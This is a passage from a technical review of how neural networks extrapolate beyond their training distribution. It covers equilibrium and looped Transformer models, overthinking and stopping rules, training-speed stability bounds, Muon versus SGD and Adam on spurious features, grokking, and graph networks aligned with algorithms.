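*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) tests networks on tasks that a linear path can't solve. In the first, the network receives a string of bits and outputs, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the second, it marks the shortest path through a picture of a maze. The networks trained on 32-bit strings and 9×9 mazes. They used convolutions, which combine only nearby positions, so information needs more iterations to cross a longer string or a larger maze.

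Anil and colleagues argue that a network benefits from extra iterations if it is path independent, meaning that its long-run behaviour is the same whatever state it starts from. For example, the rule x ← (x + 1)/2 is path independent because x approaches 1 from any starting value, whereas the result of x ← x + 1 depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

The asymptotic alignment score measures how much a network's final state depends on its starting state. To compute it, researchers run the network on several inputs from the usual starting state and record the final states. They then run each input again, starting from the final state of a different input. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two final states for each input. A score of 1 means that the two states point in the same direction.

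The table compares path-independent networks with path-dependent ones on larger mazes and longer strings than those in training. The last column gives the accuracy when Anil and colleagues searched for a starting state that would make the network answer incorrectly.

| Task and network | Alignment | Accuracy | Accuracy from worst start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13×13 maze, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
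| 13×13 maze, path dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0% |
| 64 bits, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |
| 64 bits, path dependent | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0% |

One network trained on 9×9 mazes solved every 25×25 maze in a sample of 500. Among networks with different depths, solvers and training settings, those with higher alignment tended to be more accurate when run for many iterations. Path-independent networks kept improving with more iterations, whereas path-dependent ones got worse when run for more iterations than in training.

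The correlation between alignment and accuracy could have another cause, so Anil and colleagues retrained 12 of the bit-string networks in three ways. Starting half of the training examples from random noise and randomly varying the number of iterations each raised both measures. Penalizing alignment lowered both. Some networks trained with random starts and only six iterations did poorly when run for six, but classified the 32-bit strings perfectly when run for much longer.

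These experiments are good evidence that the training changes helped, but less clear evidence about why. Varying the number of iterations directly trains the network to give the right answer after different numbers of steps, which could improve accuracy even if path independence is not the reason.

Some networks also answered correctly while ending in a small cycle of states rather than at a single fixed point. The important property was reaching the same behaviour from every start. In the networks trained with random starts, low alignment on an individual example usually meant that the iteration had diverged and the answer was wrong, so one could use the alignment score to flag doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones.

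A path-independent network can still reach a wrong final state. The networks of Decugis and colleagues are path independent by design, because the limit on A leaves only one fixed point, but they cannot extrapolate x².

### When extra iterations do not help

Running an equilibrium network for more iterations than in training brings it closer to its fixed point, but not necessarily to the right answer. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a linear model. Suppose each iteration moves the state z halfway towards a learned number θ, starting from 0, and that training uses two iterations. After two iterations, z is 0.75θ. If the target is 3, training sets θ to 4, so the states are 2 and then 3. A third iteration gives 3.5, and further ones approach 4, moving away from the target.

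Their theorem generalizes this to models whose step is linear apart from an added constant and whose loss is quadratic. If the model has enough free parameters, changing the number of iterations after training can't reduce the training loss. With fewer parameters, it can, but only by a limited amount. The theorem doesn't directly apply to test loss, although the two losses should be close when there is plenty of training data.

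Ramzi and colleagues tested four pretrained equilibrium models on language modelling, image classification, image segmentation and estimating motion in video. Extra iterations brought the states closer to a fixed point but did not consistently improve test performance. Using fewer iterations than in training almost always made it worse.

This doesn't contradict Anil and colleagues, as Ramzi and colleagues point out. Ramzi and colleagues tested on data from the training distribution, while Anil and colleagues tested on larger problems. Decugis and colleagues say their results support both papers. But they iterated on every input until it met the stopping rule and didn't compare the accuracy of shorter and longer runs on the same inputs, so their results can't show whether the extra iterations helped.

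Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiments by Decugis and colleagues. The closest recent work is *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026), in which Huang, Geng and Kolter trained networks on very hard Sudoku puzzles. Feedforward networks with 4, 16 and 64 layers solved 1.8, 2.1 and 2.6 per cent of the test puzzles. An equilibrium network trained with at most 16 iterations solved 99.8 per cent when it was run for up to 1,024 iterations from several random starting states.

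Sudoku grids are all the same size, so the inputs are of a familiar kind and only the larger number of iterations is new. The gain seems to conflict with Ramzi and colleagues' findings. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues used random starting states and added noise during training, which makes it harder for the weights to depend on a particular number of steps. The task may also matter, since the easiest puzzles needed one to five iterations and the hardest many more.

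Huang and colleagues also found fixed points that gave wrong solutions. On some puzzles, the network converged to a wrong fixed point from some starting points and to the correct one from others, so restarting helped but running longer did not. On other puzzles, every fixed point it reached was wrong, and neither more iterations nor more restarts helped.

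## Repeating layers: looped Transformers and extra computation at test time

An ordinary Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it produces an output. A looped Transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and the number of passes can change after training. It reuses its weights as an equilibrium network does, but it need not run until its state stops changing. A common version computes

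H(t) = Block( H(t−1) + H(0) ),

where H(0) contains the token vectors of the input and H(t) the vectors after t passes. Adding H(0) at every pass is known as input re-injection.

Suppose the input is a person followed by a list of relations, such as "Anna, mother, employer, city". The first pass through the repeated layers could find Anna's mother, the second the mother's employer, and the third the employer's city. Five more relations would need five more passes but no new weights. In an ordinary Transformer, each look-up happens in a different layer, so a later layer needs its own copy of any fact it looks up.

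*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) tested this with 40,000 invented facts, 5 per cent of which never appeared in a two-step question during training. A Transformer that applied a four-layer block twice learned to answer two-step questions about these held-out facts. An ordinary eight-layer Transformer, which does the same amount of computation, stayed at zero accuracy on the same questions no matter how long it trained.

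### Early recurrent networks

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of solving harder problems by running the same weights for longer. They trained convolutional networks with a repeated block on 32-bit strings, using the same odd-or-even task as Anil and colleagues. With 9 to 11 iterations, these recurrent networks solved 25 to 35 per cent of 40-bit strings, compared with 22 to 25 per cent for feedforward networks of the same depth. With extra iterations, the recurrent networks solved more than 90 per cent.

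The deepest feedforward networks could carry information as far along the string as a recurrent network run for 16 iterations, but they still failed. So the extra distance that information travels in longer runs doesn't explain the gain.

When the networks ran for far more iterations than in training, their outputs deteriorated and the gains stopped. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this overthinking. To prevent it, they gave the network the input again at every iteration and introduced progressive training, which runs the network for a random number of iterations without computing gradients, then trains it to reach the solution in a random number of additional iterations. Progressive training discourages the network from learning behaviour tied to a particular iteration. With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings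 handled 512-bit strings, and networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved mazes as large as 201×201.

### Runs that differ only beyond the training lengths

Looped Transformers can extrapolate, but their success depends heavily on the random seed. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. It used 32 seeds and compared a looped three-layer block with ordinary Transformers of 3 and 60 layers. Some looped networks stayed accurate on much longer numbers, while others with similar training accuracy collapsed soon after 20 digits.

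According to the paper's main text, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.9 and 0.5 percentage points for the ordinary Transformers, 8.7 for networks that always looped 20 times, and 12.2 for networks that looped once per digit. The paper's summary table lists 7.4 and 9.9 for the looped networks instead. The ordinary Transformers varied less partly because they all failed soon after 20 digits, which left little room for variation.

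These figures count an answer as correct if it is right after any number of passes up to the number of digits plus two. In use, a network needs a stopping rule that works without knowing the answer. Kuo and colleagues attribute the instability to a spurious correlation between input length and number of passes. A network that always stops after n passes on an input of length n only has to be right after pass n.

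They tried two remedies. One randomly varied the number of training passes, keeping it within 5 of n. The other trained a small additional output to choose the number of passes, rewarding choices that led to a low loss. The table gives mean percentage accuracy on lengths 20 to 60 when each network used its own stopping rule.

| Task | Always 20 passes | n passes | Random, n ± 5 | Learned stopping |
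|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 17.8 | 14.3 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| One bracket type | 51.8 | 34.2 | 85.4 | 93.2 |
| List distinct symbols | 24.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| Copying | 33.0 | 43.8 | 54.4 | 41.3 |

Learned stopping did best on three tasks, although it still got most of the longer additions wrong. On copying, the variation between runs fell from 13.2 points with n passes to 2.7 with learned stopping, but the runs converged on a procedure that extrapolated poorly. Training at several nearby depths favours procedures whose answers stay the same from one pass to the next, but those answers can still be wrong on longer inputs.

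### More hops, then overthinking

Kohli and colleagues trained networks on questions that chain up to 12 hops, where each hop looks up one relation. With the same number of passes as in training, the networks could barely go beyond the training depth. With more passes at test time, a network trained with 6 passes reached 14 hops, and one trained with 8 reached 19. A network trained with a random number of passes between 2 and 8 also reached 19 hops.

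Training with random depths also helped the network learn longer chains. When the chains were lengthened until the network could no longer learn them, it reached about 20 hops, compared with 16 for a network trained with 8 passes.

Adding passes eventually made the predictions worse. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score among the wrong answers. At every chain length, the gap grew to a peak and then shrank as passes were added. The peak was lower for longer chains, so fewer extra passes could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Training at random depths slowed the decline, and re-injecting the input did not eliminate it.

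A stopping rule can limit the damage. A simple rule stops when the output probabilities barely change between passes, but here it often stopped too early, while the probability was still spread across several answers. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring low entropy, meaning that most of the probability is on a few answers.

### Computing an answer and keeping it

A network that overthinks may never have learned the right steps, or it may have computed the answer and then lost it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, separated these cases with a task whose prompt contains a table of rules giving the next state and an output for each state and input symbol. The network has to follow the rules through 32 symbols and report the last state and output.

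Networks trained to answer after 32 passes got every test example right after 32 passes. Their accuracy on the same examples fell to 60.8 per cent after 33 passes and 22.3 per cent after 64.

The networks had nevertheless learned the steps. The answer for the kth symbol first appeared at pass k. When the researchers replaced the vector at position 8 after pass 8 with the corresponding vector from another input, all later answers followed the other input's state. This happened in all 237 test pairs in each of ten networks.

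Training had not penalised the networks for losing an answer after computing it. If the loss sometimes depends on the answer at position 8 after 32 passes, the network has to preserve that answer for 24 more passes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained networks on one randomly chosen position per example instead of always the last, and accuracy after 64 passes rose to 99.8 per cent. Varying the number of passes during training also helped. Accuracy after 64 passes was 30.0 per cent for networks always trained with 36 passes, and 85.6 per cent for networks trained with between 32 and 40.

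Progressive training did not help in this setting. Two of three networks never learned the full task, and the third fell to 26.6 per cent by pass 96. A control with the same random exits but complete gradients kept 97.9 per cent at pass 64, which suggests that the random exits were the useful part. The experiment adapts the method to a different architecture and used only three seeds, so it doesn't contradict the maze results.

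Stopping each position separately can also reduce accuracy if a position stops as soon as its answer appears. In the networks that kept 99.8 per cent of their answers, holding each position's vector fixed at that point reduced accuracy to 4.1 per cent. Waiting two more passes restored it. In the maze network of Bansal and colleagues, the network solved none of 32 mazes when the researchers froze each pixel as its answer arrived, but all of them when they waited four more iterations. Later positions evidently need updates that earlier positions receive after their answers are ready.

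### Decaying states and uncorrected errors

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined why looped networks fail on very long chains. They trained two kinds on chains of up to 11 hops. The first re-injects the input and runs for a number of passes that depends on the input's length. It keeps the current entity at a single position while its attention moves along the list of relations. The second receives the input once and is trained with random depths. Its intermediate answers appear at successive positions along the list.

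In both networks, the internal states decayed on long inputs. The re-injecting network took the right next step only 5.5 per cent of the time for relations 12 to 19 of a 30-token input. Liang and colleagues replaced the vector that held the current entity with the vector from the same pass when the network ran on only the first 20 tokens. This raised accuracy to 83.6 per cent without changing the relations' own vectors, so the carried state had caused most of the errors. In the other network, the peak probability of the right intermediate entity fell from 0.982 at hop 5 to 0.713 at hop 16.

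A state can also become useless while its content remains readable. After extra passes in the second network, one intermediate entity was still readable in 96.9 per cent of cases, but the score for the correct next step had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a fixed vector to the state raised it to 0.698.

The second source of failure is that the networks rarely correct an error. If step k goes wrong with probability hₖ when all earlier steps were right, the probability that a chain of K steps is entirely correct is

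(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K).

If the error rate is 1 per cent at every step, accuracy is 90 per cent after 11 steps, 74 per cent after 30 and 37 per cent after 100. Decaying states raise the error rate at later steps, so accuracy falls faster than it would at a constant error rate.

### A guarantee for graph connectivity

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, prove how far a simplified looped Transformer extrapolates and when more passes do harm. Its task is to decide, for every pair of nodes in a graph, whether a path connects them. The input is a matrix P that spreads information from each node to its neighbours. Each pass cubes the matrix, so t passes spread the information 3ᵗ steps. With N nodes, the state after t passes is

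E + q(t) · ( P^(3ᵗ) − E ), where q(t) = γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2).

Every entry of E is 1/N, and γ is a number that training determines. If γ were 1, the network would compute the powers of P exactly and extra passes would be harmless. But after the K passes used in training, the information has not quite finished spreading, and mixing in a little of E reduces the remaining error. The best value is

q(K) = κ / (κ + δ),

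where δ is the average squared error left after 3ᴷ steps, and κ is the average number of separate components minus one. Training therefore makes γ slightly less than 1. Each further pass roughly cubes q, and the state drifts towards E, in which every pair of nodes looks connected.

In one example, the network trained with three passes on eight separate 4-node paths. It then correctly identified every connection in two separate 16-node paths using six passes. For these graphs, the formulas give q = 0.9998 after 3 passes, 0.994 after 6, 0.61 after 10 and 0.22 after 11. The theorem guarantees correct answers from 6 to 10 passes, and at 11 the network would report false connections.

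A second theorem shows how many extra passes can be chosen from the training data alone. Let H be the number of passes that the hardest training graph needs, by the theorem's measure. For large H, and under a condition on the training graphs, the guaranteed number of passes beyond K scales as H · 3^(K−H). At a given H, one more training pass therefore roughly triples that number.

Training with more passes can also make learning harder. In one comparison with equal computation, networks with up to 4 passes converged, but those with 6 or 8 stayed near their initial loss. The guarantees assume linear attention, no MLP, unlimited training data, special starting weights and the same number of nodes in training and testing. They show that training at a fixed depth can lead to overthinking even when the network has learned nearly the right step.

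### Re-injection, fixed points and decay

A loop that receives its input only at the start can lose information about that input as it repeats. For example, repeating x ← x/2 leads to 0 from any starting value, whereas repeating x ← x/2 + u leads to 2u, which depends on the input u. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that stable fixed points can vary smoothly with the input if the network re-injects it at each step. Without re-injection, the weights determine the fixed points, and the input can only select among them. In the looped language models studied in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), re-injection made fixed points stable with most kinds of normalisation, and every configuration without re-injection was unstable.

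Driving the state to a fixed point prevents overthinking if the fixed point is the right answer. But some tasks require every pass to change the state. In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) trained looped Transformers on Rule 30, a rule that repeatedly updates a row of 64 black or white cells. Each pass had to perform one update. The networks trained on 1 to 12 updates, with five seeds per design. The table shows how often they got the whole row right after 60 updates, and for how many updates accuracy stayed at or above 95 per cent.

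| State carried to the next pass | Right at 60 | Reach of 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0% | 18–31 |
| All of it, with input re-injection | 0% | 19–25 |
| 90 per cent of it | 99.6% | 60, the end of the test |
| About 14 per cent, with re-injection | 99.95% | 60, the end of the test |

The third design makes the state x decay on each pass by replacing x + Δ(x) with 0.9x + Δ(x), where Δ(x) is what the block adds. Small errors then halved within 6 passes, compared with 39 when the network carried over the whole state. The fourth uses the scaling from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), a method for driving a loop to a fixed point. The scaling worked here because it also shrinks errors, while training on successive updates kept the state changing. But when Kavuncu and Hafez combined decay with a learned gate on each update, only two of five networks stayed accurate to 60 updates.

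### Whether training finds the reusable step

Looping gives a network enough computation, but training still has to find a step that keeps working when repeated. *DART* (2026) identifies a severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions as a key obstacle to solving hard problems after learning from easy ones. *PAR* (2026) narrows the range of possible steps by defining what each pass should compute, which requires knowing a suitable procedure beforehand.

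Correct answers on longer problems don't prove that a network learned the intended step. In one task from Liang and colleagues, each step multiplies a running value by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. If the modulus is 50 and the last multiplier is 10, the answer depends only on the previous value's remainder after division by 5, so the network can lose much of the information about that value and still answer correctly. With a modulus of 50, the re-injecting network extrapolated although its early intermediate values were hard to recover from its states. With a prime modulus, each step requires the full previous value unless the multiplier is divisible by the modulus. The re-injecting network extrapolated with every composite modulus tested but only one prime, 11. The other network failed on all the primes tested.

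Most of the evidence from large language models concerns depths used in training. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reports that looped models pretrained on 0.8 to 7.7 trillion tokens benefit from extra passes within the range used in training. It also cites experiments that added loops to the Qwen3 models after pretraining. The looped versions did worse at equal test-time computation when the number of passes was fixed, but adapting the number helped.

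## Whether faster convergence prevents overfitting to the distribution

Decugis and colleagues also credit the extrapolation of implicit networks to fast convergence. On the task of returning ten numbers unchanged, they report that the implicit model "reaches equilibrium after only 4 training iterations" and argue that this limits overfitting, while MLPs and Transformers of similar size overfit. If they are right, speeding up training or stopping it early could be an easy way to make networks extrapolate better.

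### What converges, and how fast

"Faster convergence" could mean that training needs fewer optimiser steps (weight updates), that a trained network needs fewer fixed-point iterations to find its hidden state for one input, or that someone stops training early.

Decugis and colleagues may be counting fixed-point iterations here, although "training iterations" suggests weight updates. They otherwise use "equilibrium" for the fixed point of the hidden state, and the other counts they report are of fixed-point iterations.

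If the 4 is also a count of fixed-point iterations, the change in the hidden state fell below the threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁶ within four iterations. Assuming the first change was about 1 and each later change was a constant fraction of the one before, that fraction was at most about 0.014. The hidden units would then have hardly influenced one another, which fits the simpler explanation that the direct linear path from input to output produced most of the prediction. A low count doesn't limit overfitting by itself, because a converged network's prediction depends on where the fixed point is, not on how many iterations it took to reach it.

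If the 4 refers to weight updates, the evidence is a comparison between different architectures. Testing the claim would require training the same network at different speeds to the same training loss and comparing the errors outside the training range. The closest test in the paper compares learning curves for adding 100 numbers, with training inputs between 1 and 2 and test inputs between 2 and 5. The MLP's test loss exploded, while the implicit network's came close to zero. Because these networks also differed in whether they had a linear path, the curves can't isolate the effect of speed. Decugis and colleagues also didn't compare networks stopped early with networks trained for longer.

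### Why fewer training steps can reduce overfitting

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) gives a well-known theoretical argument for short training, based on stability. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model's loss on any input. A model that depends so little on each example can't have memorised many of them, so its average loss on the training examples must be close to its average loss on fresh ones.

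The proof compares two copies of a model trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on datasets of n examples that differ in only one example. The copies start from the same weights and are trained with the same random choices. The loss is convex in the weights, as it is for a linear model with the squared loss, and it changes by at most L times the size of any change in the weights.

1. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both datasets share. If the step size is small enough, such a step can't move the copies further apart.
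2. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. It moves the copies apart by at most 2αL, where α is the step size.
3. After T steps, the expected distance between the copies is therefore at most 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes. Multiplying by L gives the largest expected difference in loss.

The expected gap between the loss on the training examples and the loss on fresh ones is then at most

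(2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

With L = 1, 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the step sizes add up to 100 and the bound is 0.02. After 500,000 such steps the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing for a loss between 0 and 1.

The bound depends on the sum of the step sizes, so taking half as many steps of twice the size doesn't improve it. Long training isn't always harmful. Hardt and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't grow with the number of steps when the loss is strongly convex, which a penalty on large weights can ensure.

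The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so only a weaker bound applies. This bound holds only if the step size shrinks at least as fast as c/t, where t is the step number, and it depends heavily on β, which limits how sharply the loss can curve. With L = c = 1, 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.03 for β = 1 but 0.51 for β = 10.

Hardt and colleagues write that fast training "by itself is sufficient to prevent overfitting", by which they mean the gap in loss between training examples and fresh examples from the same distribution. Decugis and colleagues use the word for errors outside that distribution, which the theorem doesn't bound. Stability limits how much any single training example can affect the loss on a shifted input, but that loss can still be large. In the earlier example of x + c · max(0, x − 1), no training example between 0 and 1 changes c, so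 c is perfectly stable, yet the predictions above 1 can be far off.

### Changing the speed and changing the path

In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained a linear model with each gradient divided by its length. The model converged much faster than under ordinary gradient descent, but its weights followed the same trajectory. Two models at the same point on a trajectory have the same weights and make the same predictions on every input, so faster convergence alone did not improve extrapolation in this model.

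The optimiser Muon changes both how fast a network trains and the path its weights take during training. Developers of several large language models, including DeepSeek-V4, have adopted it because it trains networks faster than older methods. The gradient for one layer's weights is a matrix that combines perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Ordinary gradient descent moves further along the stronger directions. Before updating the weights, Muon sets all the nonzero singular values to 1, a step called orthogonalisation. If the singular values are 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second, whereas Muon moves equally far along both. In practice, Muon also averages the gradient over recent steps and orthogonalises it only approximately.

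Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that this removes a simplicity bias that can be useful. They analyse a two-layer network without nonlinearities, trained with the squared loss from very small starting weights. The target function is a sum of components with different strengths. Under gradient descent, the learned strength σ of a component with true strength s changes at the rate

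dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

A component grows slowly while its learned strength σ is small, and components with low true strength grow more slowly than those with high true strength. Suppose the true strengths are 2 and 0.5, and both learned strengths start at 0.001. At time 3, the network has learned 99 per cent of the stronger component but only 4 per cent of the weaker one.

Under a simplified version of Muon, with exact orthogonalisation and no averaging, the learned strengths of both components grow as t² until they reach their targets, the weaker at time 0.71 and the stronger at time 1.41. The simplified Muon therefore learns both components together, whereas gradient descent passes through a simple solution with one component before adding the next.

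### A dim pixel and a bright one

To see what this means for spurious features, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits with one extra pixel lit. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so the pixel and the digit's shape each predicted every training label. They then tested the network on images without the extra pixel and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

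With SGD, the network relied on shape alone for much of training. At the end, it still followed the shape more often than the pixel when the two disagreed, and this didn't change in a run ten times as long. With Muon, the network began to use the pixel earlier and ended up following it more often. A linear classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so the networks differed mainly in how much weight they gave each feature.

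When the pixel was dim, the SGD network was more accurate than the Muon network on digits without the pixel, but when the pixel was bright, it was less accurate. According to the researchers' theory, this is because gradient descent learns the stronger feature first, which is the digit's shape when the pixel is dim and the pixel itself when it is bright. The same reversal occurred when only 90 or 95 per cent of the training images contained the pixel. In that case the researchers had to compare the networks on digits with the wrong pixel, because all the networks were almost perfectly accurate on digits without one.

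These comparisons use the highest accuracy each network reached during training. Someone who had no test images with a missing or misplaced pixel would not know when to stop training to get that accuracy.

The brightness result helps reconcile the experiment with earlier evidence in Muon's favour. Vasudeva and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in 99 per cent of training images. Colour made up the strongest components of these images, and shape made up weaker ones. Muon improved on the minority group sooner than two other optimisers with normalised steps. The researchers also used images of a digit above a vehicle, in which the vehicle always matched the label and the digit matched it 95 per cent of the time. Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD throughout training on these images.

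Muon compares less favourably with Adam, an older optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. On the digit-and-vehicle images, Adam eventually caught up with Muon. When Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the shortcut, Adam had a higher worst-group accuracy than Muon. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, the two optimisers performed comparably after more training.

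Muon's theoretical advantage in this work is also temporary. For a linear model trained on classes of unequal size, Vasudeva and colleagues prove that simplified Muon has a lower loss on the rarest class than gradient descent does, but only until it first fits that class. Both methods later converge to the same solution.

Muon may help more consistently when the shift consists of corrupted inputs. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers and language models of up to 354 million parameters, giving each optimiser the same training budget. The networks trained with Muon did better than the others on corrupted images and text. They also had larger margins at nearly every layer, which Ruan and colleagues link to their robustness. With a larger margin, it takes more noise to change a prediction. But larger margins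 don't protect against a cue that reverses, because a network can get them from the cue itself.

### Learning a rule that several tasks share

A network can also fail outside its training distribution because it learned related tasks separately. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source represented the numbers 1 to 4 with its own four vectors, and the network had to turn each number into a fixed output vector. Each source and destination had its own layer, but all shared one hidden layer. In training, each source appeared with only two destinations, so training covered 14 of the 49 possible pairings.

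The network trained with SGD gave the right outputs for all 49 pairings, while the one trained with the simplified Muon fitted the 14 training pairings perfectly but did poorly on the rest. Under gradient descent, a representation that many pairings share grows faster because each pairing adds to its gradient. Muon's orthogonalisation removes that advantage, so training no longer favours the shared solution over separate ones. The SGD network's hidden layer used about four directions, which is all the task needs, while the Muon network's used many more.

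Attention heads in a Transformer may likewise learn related rules together or separately. Dragutinović and colleagues prove that, in a single layer of linear attention, gradient descent learns one head at a time, while simplified Muon learns all of them at once. They then trained a two-layer Transformer with ordinary softmax attention to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. With a step of 3, for example, a sequence could run 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The Transformer trained with SGD predicted sequences with the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as those with a step of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly on the −2 sequences.

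This advantage of SGD disappeared when the researchers replaced the squared loss with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, added MLPs after the attention layers, or reduced the size of the heads. Ordinary language models use cross-entropy, normalisation and MLPs, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that SGD would make them extrapolate better. Researchers also don't yet know how to train large language models stably with SGD.

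Adam and its variant AdamW, which adds a penalty on large weights, also failed on the new step. AdamW learned it when the researchers switched on the weights gradually, head by head, although success varied greatly with the learning rate. Presenting the steps in a gradual order didn't help Muon. These results support the idea that the order in which parts of the network learn matters more than the speed. However, the experiments are small, and Dragutinović and colleagues say that how Muon behaves at larger scale remains an open question.

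### Stopping before the core feature arrives

Early stopping limits memorisation, but it also preserves whatever the network learned first. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that a common enough spurious feature contributes more to the output with each early training step. As in Fazla and Hashemi's analysis, the spurious feature overtakes the core feature if it is strong enough and much more common in one class than in the other. A network stopped at this stage would rely mostly on the spurious feature.

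Training for longer helps in some cases. In the XOR problem of LaBonte and Muthukumar, a network that had first learned only the cue could later learn the core feature if the minority group was large enough. But in the linear example of Puli and colleagues, the classifier still relied on the shortcut after 10,000 passes through the data, and had just memorised the minority examples.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found early stopping crucial on many datasets for training methods that give minority groups more weight. On Waterbirds, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6 per cent with early stopping, compared with 68.8 per cent for ordinary training. But early stopping mostly protected the final classifier. The features inside the networks were about equally good with or without it, since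 worst-group accuracy was similar once the researchers had retrained only the last layer.

### When much longer training helps

In grokking, a network becomes accurate on new examples long after it has fitted the training examples. In the classic form, the new examples come from the training distribution. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) reports that networks grokked sooner with Muon than with AdamW, reaching 95 per cent validation accuracy after an average of 103 passes through the data instead of 153.

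Generalising sooner doesn't guarantee lasting accuracy. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) trained small Transformers on modular arithmetic. The median time to sustained generalisation was 5,400 steps with Muon and 8,300 with AdamW. But on subtraction, the Muon network's accuracy later fell below 95 per cent in 18 evaluations, and once to 1.5 per cent. The AdamW network had no such lapses.

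*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) distinguishes classic grokking from structural grokking, in which a network switches from a rule that works only on the training distribution to one that also works outside it. For example, a network that turns statements into questions could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the same result for "the dog can swim", but for "the dog that has barked can swim", the first rule wrongly moves "has" instead of "can".

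*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) found that Transformers could make this switch long after their accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution had levelled off. Accuracy outside the distribution sometimes became almost perfect. Stopping training when held-out accuracy levelled off, as is common, would have missed most of the improvement. Very small and very deep Transformers rarely or never made the switch.

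When a question combines two facts, the benefit of long training depends on how the facts combine. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) tested networks on facts that had never appeared in such questions during training. After long training, the networks could compare two of these facts, such as two people's ages, but they never learned to chain them, as in finding the nationality of someone's spouse. For a comparison, the network can look up both facts in the same layers. Chaining requires a second copy of the fact in a later layer, and training does not reward storing it. Looped Transformers avoid the need for this copy.

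*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied Transformers that share weights between layers and found that they learned the procedure for chaining facts early in training. Continued training gradually extended this procedure to facts that had appeared in few training questions.

The training data must also contain enough examples of the rule. In *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), which used real-world facts, networks trained on the original comparison questions reached 100 per cent training accuracy but never improved outside the training distribution. After the researchers added more examples, accuracy outside the distribution rose late in training for comparisons but stayed low for chains of facts.

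## Building the structure of the task into the network

Few tasks are linear as a whole, but many consist of linear steps joined by one or two nonlinear ones. Xu and colleagues proposed building the nonlinear steps into the architecture or the input features, so that the MLPs inside the network have only linear steps to learn, which ReLU networks can extrapolate.

The linear algorithmic alignment hypothesis concerns networks that contain several MLPs. If replacing each MLP with some linear function would make the whole network compute the target, the hypothesis is that gradient descent can learn the target to any desired accuracy from some training set that covers only part of the domain. The steps built into the network may matter little on the training distribution, because an MLP can approximate them there.

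### Shortest paths and other graph problems

A graph neural network (GNN) keeps a list of numbers for each node of a graph. In each round, an MLP takes as input a node's numbers, a neighbour's numbers and the weight of the edge between them. The network then combines the outputs for all the neighbours, usually by adding them, to get the node's new numbers.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest paths in a similar way. Let dₖ(u) be the length of the shortest path from a source to node u that uses at most k edges, and let w(v, u) be the weight of the edge from v to u. Then

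dₖ(u) = min over v of [ dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u) ],

where v runs over the neighbours of u and u itself, at distance zero. If u has neighbours at distances 3 and 5, with edges of weight 4 and 1, the candidates are 7 and 6 and the new distance is 6.

If the GNN takes the minimum over neighbours, the MLP only has to add two numbers. If the GNN adds the outputs instead, it has to recover the minimum from a sum. It could compute exp(−5s) for each candidate length s, add the results, and apply −ln(·)/5 to the total. For the candidates 7 and 6, this gives 5.999. But the MLPs would then have to learn an exponential and a logarithm, and ReLU networks continue both as straight lines outside the training range.

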